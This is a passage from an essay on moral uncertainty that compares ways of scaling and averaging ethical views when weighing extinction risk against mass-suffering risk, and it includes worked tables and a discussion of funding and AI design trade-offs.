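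But neither view requires flourishing to score 1. Each view sets only the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes, so multiplying all its scores by a thousand wouldn't change its recommendations. The multiplier matters only when someone averages the views. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes several ways to choose it. Best-to-zero scaling makes the gap between the best outcome and one with no value, which here is extinction, the same size in every view. Worst-to-zero scaling does the same for the gap between extinction and the worst outcome, and full-range scaling does it for the gap between the worst outcome and the best.

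| Scaling | Policy's value if *k* = 1 | Policy's value if *k* = 1,000 | Average | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-to-zero | 0.0096 | −0.1902 | −0.0903 | Reject |
| Worst-to-zero | 0.0096 | −0.0002 | 0.0047 | Approve |
| Full range | 0.0048 | −0.0002 | 0.0023 | Approve |

The probabilities and the government's confidence in each view are the same in every row. Best-to-zero scaling compares the threshold of 49 with the ordinary average of the two values of *k*, 1 and 1,000, which is 500.5. Worst-to-zero scaling compares the same threshold with their harmonic mean, which is only about 2 because small values dominate it.

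Choosing between them depends on what the two views disagree about. Someone with a *k* of 1,000 might think happiness is as good as other people believe but suffering is far worse, which supports best-to-zero scaling. Or they might agree with everyone else about how bad suffering is but think happiness matters very little, which supports worst-to-zero scaling. The same ranking of gambles fits both descriptions, so a person's choices alone can't show which is right.

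Under best-to-zero scaling, an extreme view can dominate the average *k* even if almost nobody believes it. Suppose the government is nearly certain that *k* is 1 but gives a small probability to its being a million. The average passes 49 once that probability exceeds about 1 in 21,000. For a lexical view, *k* is infinite, so any probability above zero is enough. The average can also be infinite when every *k* is finite, for example if views with *k* at 10, 100, 1,000 and so on are each half as plausible as the one before.

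Worst-to-zero scaling has the opposite problem. The evaluator who sees no loss in missing happiness would value the world authority at −0.0002, and a believer in equal weights would outweigh that evaluator by 48 to 1. Someone who valued happiness a thousand times as much as suffering would set *k* at a thousandth and value the policy at about 9.8, which would dominate everyone else's valuations.

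MacAskill and Moorhouse give a more detailed example in *No Easy Eutopia*, using three utilitarian views that they treat as equally likely. One sets no limit on how good or bad a future can be, another limits both, and the third limits only how good it can be. "Common-sense utopia" is a happy civilisation confined to the solar system.

| Outcome | No limits | Both limited | Only good limited | Chance under cautious plan | Chance under ambitious plan |
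|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5% | 70% |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 90% | 0% |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5% | 20% |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 | 0% | 10% |

These scores already use best-to-zero scaling, and the cautious plan wins with an average of 0.53 to the ambitious plan's −333. The ambitious plan scores 0.6 on two of the views and loses only because it scores −999 on the third, which limits how good an outcome can be but not how bad. Worst-to-zero scaling divides that view's scores by 10,000, and the ambitious plan then wins by 0.37 to 0.27. It also wins under full-range scaling, by 0.17 to 0.14.

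MacAskill and Moorhouse reject all three methods because their results depend on the size of the reachable universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that it was over a billion times larger than they had thought. On a view that sets no limit on value, the best and worst futures then became over a billion times more extreme. The three methods would therefore have required people to give that view less than a billionth of its former influence over choices of a fixed size. It seems absurd for an astronomical discovery to make a moral view irrelevant.

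One alternative is to scale every view's scores to have the same variance across a fixed set of possible outcomes, so that no view has higher stakes in general. With the starting probabilities in the world-authority example, the scores have a standard deviation of about 0.31 when *k* is 1 and 31.6 when *k* is 1,000. Dividing each view's scores by their standard deviation makes the average positive, so the government approves the policy. But this result depends on the probabilities used to calculate the variance, which include the very uncertain chance of mass suffering.

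Another option is to compare views in pairs and look for something each pair agrees on. A utilitarian who sets no limits and one who limits only the good seem to agree about how bad suffering is. Those who limit only the good and those who limit both good and bad seem to agree about how good the best future is. If so, the scores in the column without limits should be multiplied by 10,000, and the ambitious plan wins by about 1,667 to 167. An extreme view still dominates the result, but it is now the view that places the most value on a huge, excellent future.

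MacAskill and Moorhouse draw no strong conclusion about which method is right. An organisation that averages across moral views should therefore publish its results under several methods. If it publishes just one average, it hides a choice of method that could reverse the recommendation.

### Which decisions depend on the scale

The scale makes no difference when a policy reduces both extinction and mass suffering without making anything else worse. Scher and colleagues propose an international halt to the development of superintelligence. They accept that a halt would create some risk of authoritarian rule but think the risk is smaller than on the current path. If they are right, the halt would make both extinction and authoritarian rule less likely, and calling all of p(doom) "extinction" wouldn't undermine the proposal. But if they are wrong about authoritarianism, the halt could resemble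 the world authority, and *k* would matter.

The scale also doesn't matter when every plausible value of *k* is on the same side of the threshold. If a measure removes a million times as much extinction risk as it adds suffering risk, only someone with a *k* of about a million or more, or someone who thinks extinction would be little or no loss, has a reason to oppose it. An analyst can check this before working on moral theory.

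The scale matters most when a funder has to divide a limited budget. Shelters and vaccines mainly help people survive, while legal protection for digital minds and research on preventing AI systems from carrying out threats mainly reduce suffering. Preventing a given chance of mass suffering is worth 11 times as much as preventing the same chance of extinction when *k* is 10, and 1,001 times as much when *k* is 1,000. The funder would still need to know how much each project costs and how much it changes each risk.

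The top of the scale also matters for AI design choices that lower one risk while raising another, such as making systems more obedient or teaching them human values. A developer who tracked only the total probability of catastrophe could make either change, see that probability fall, and not notice that the remaining catastrophes had become worse.
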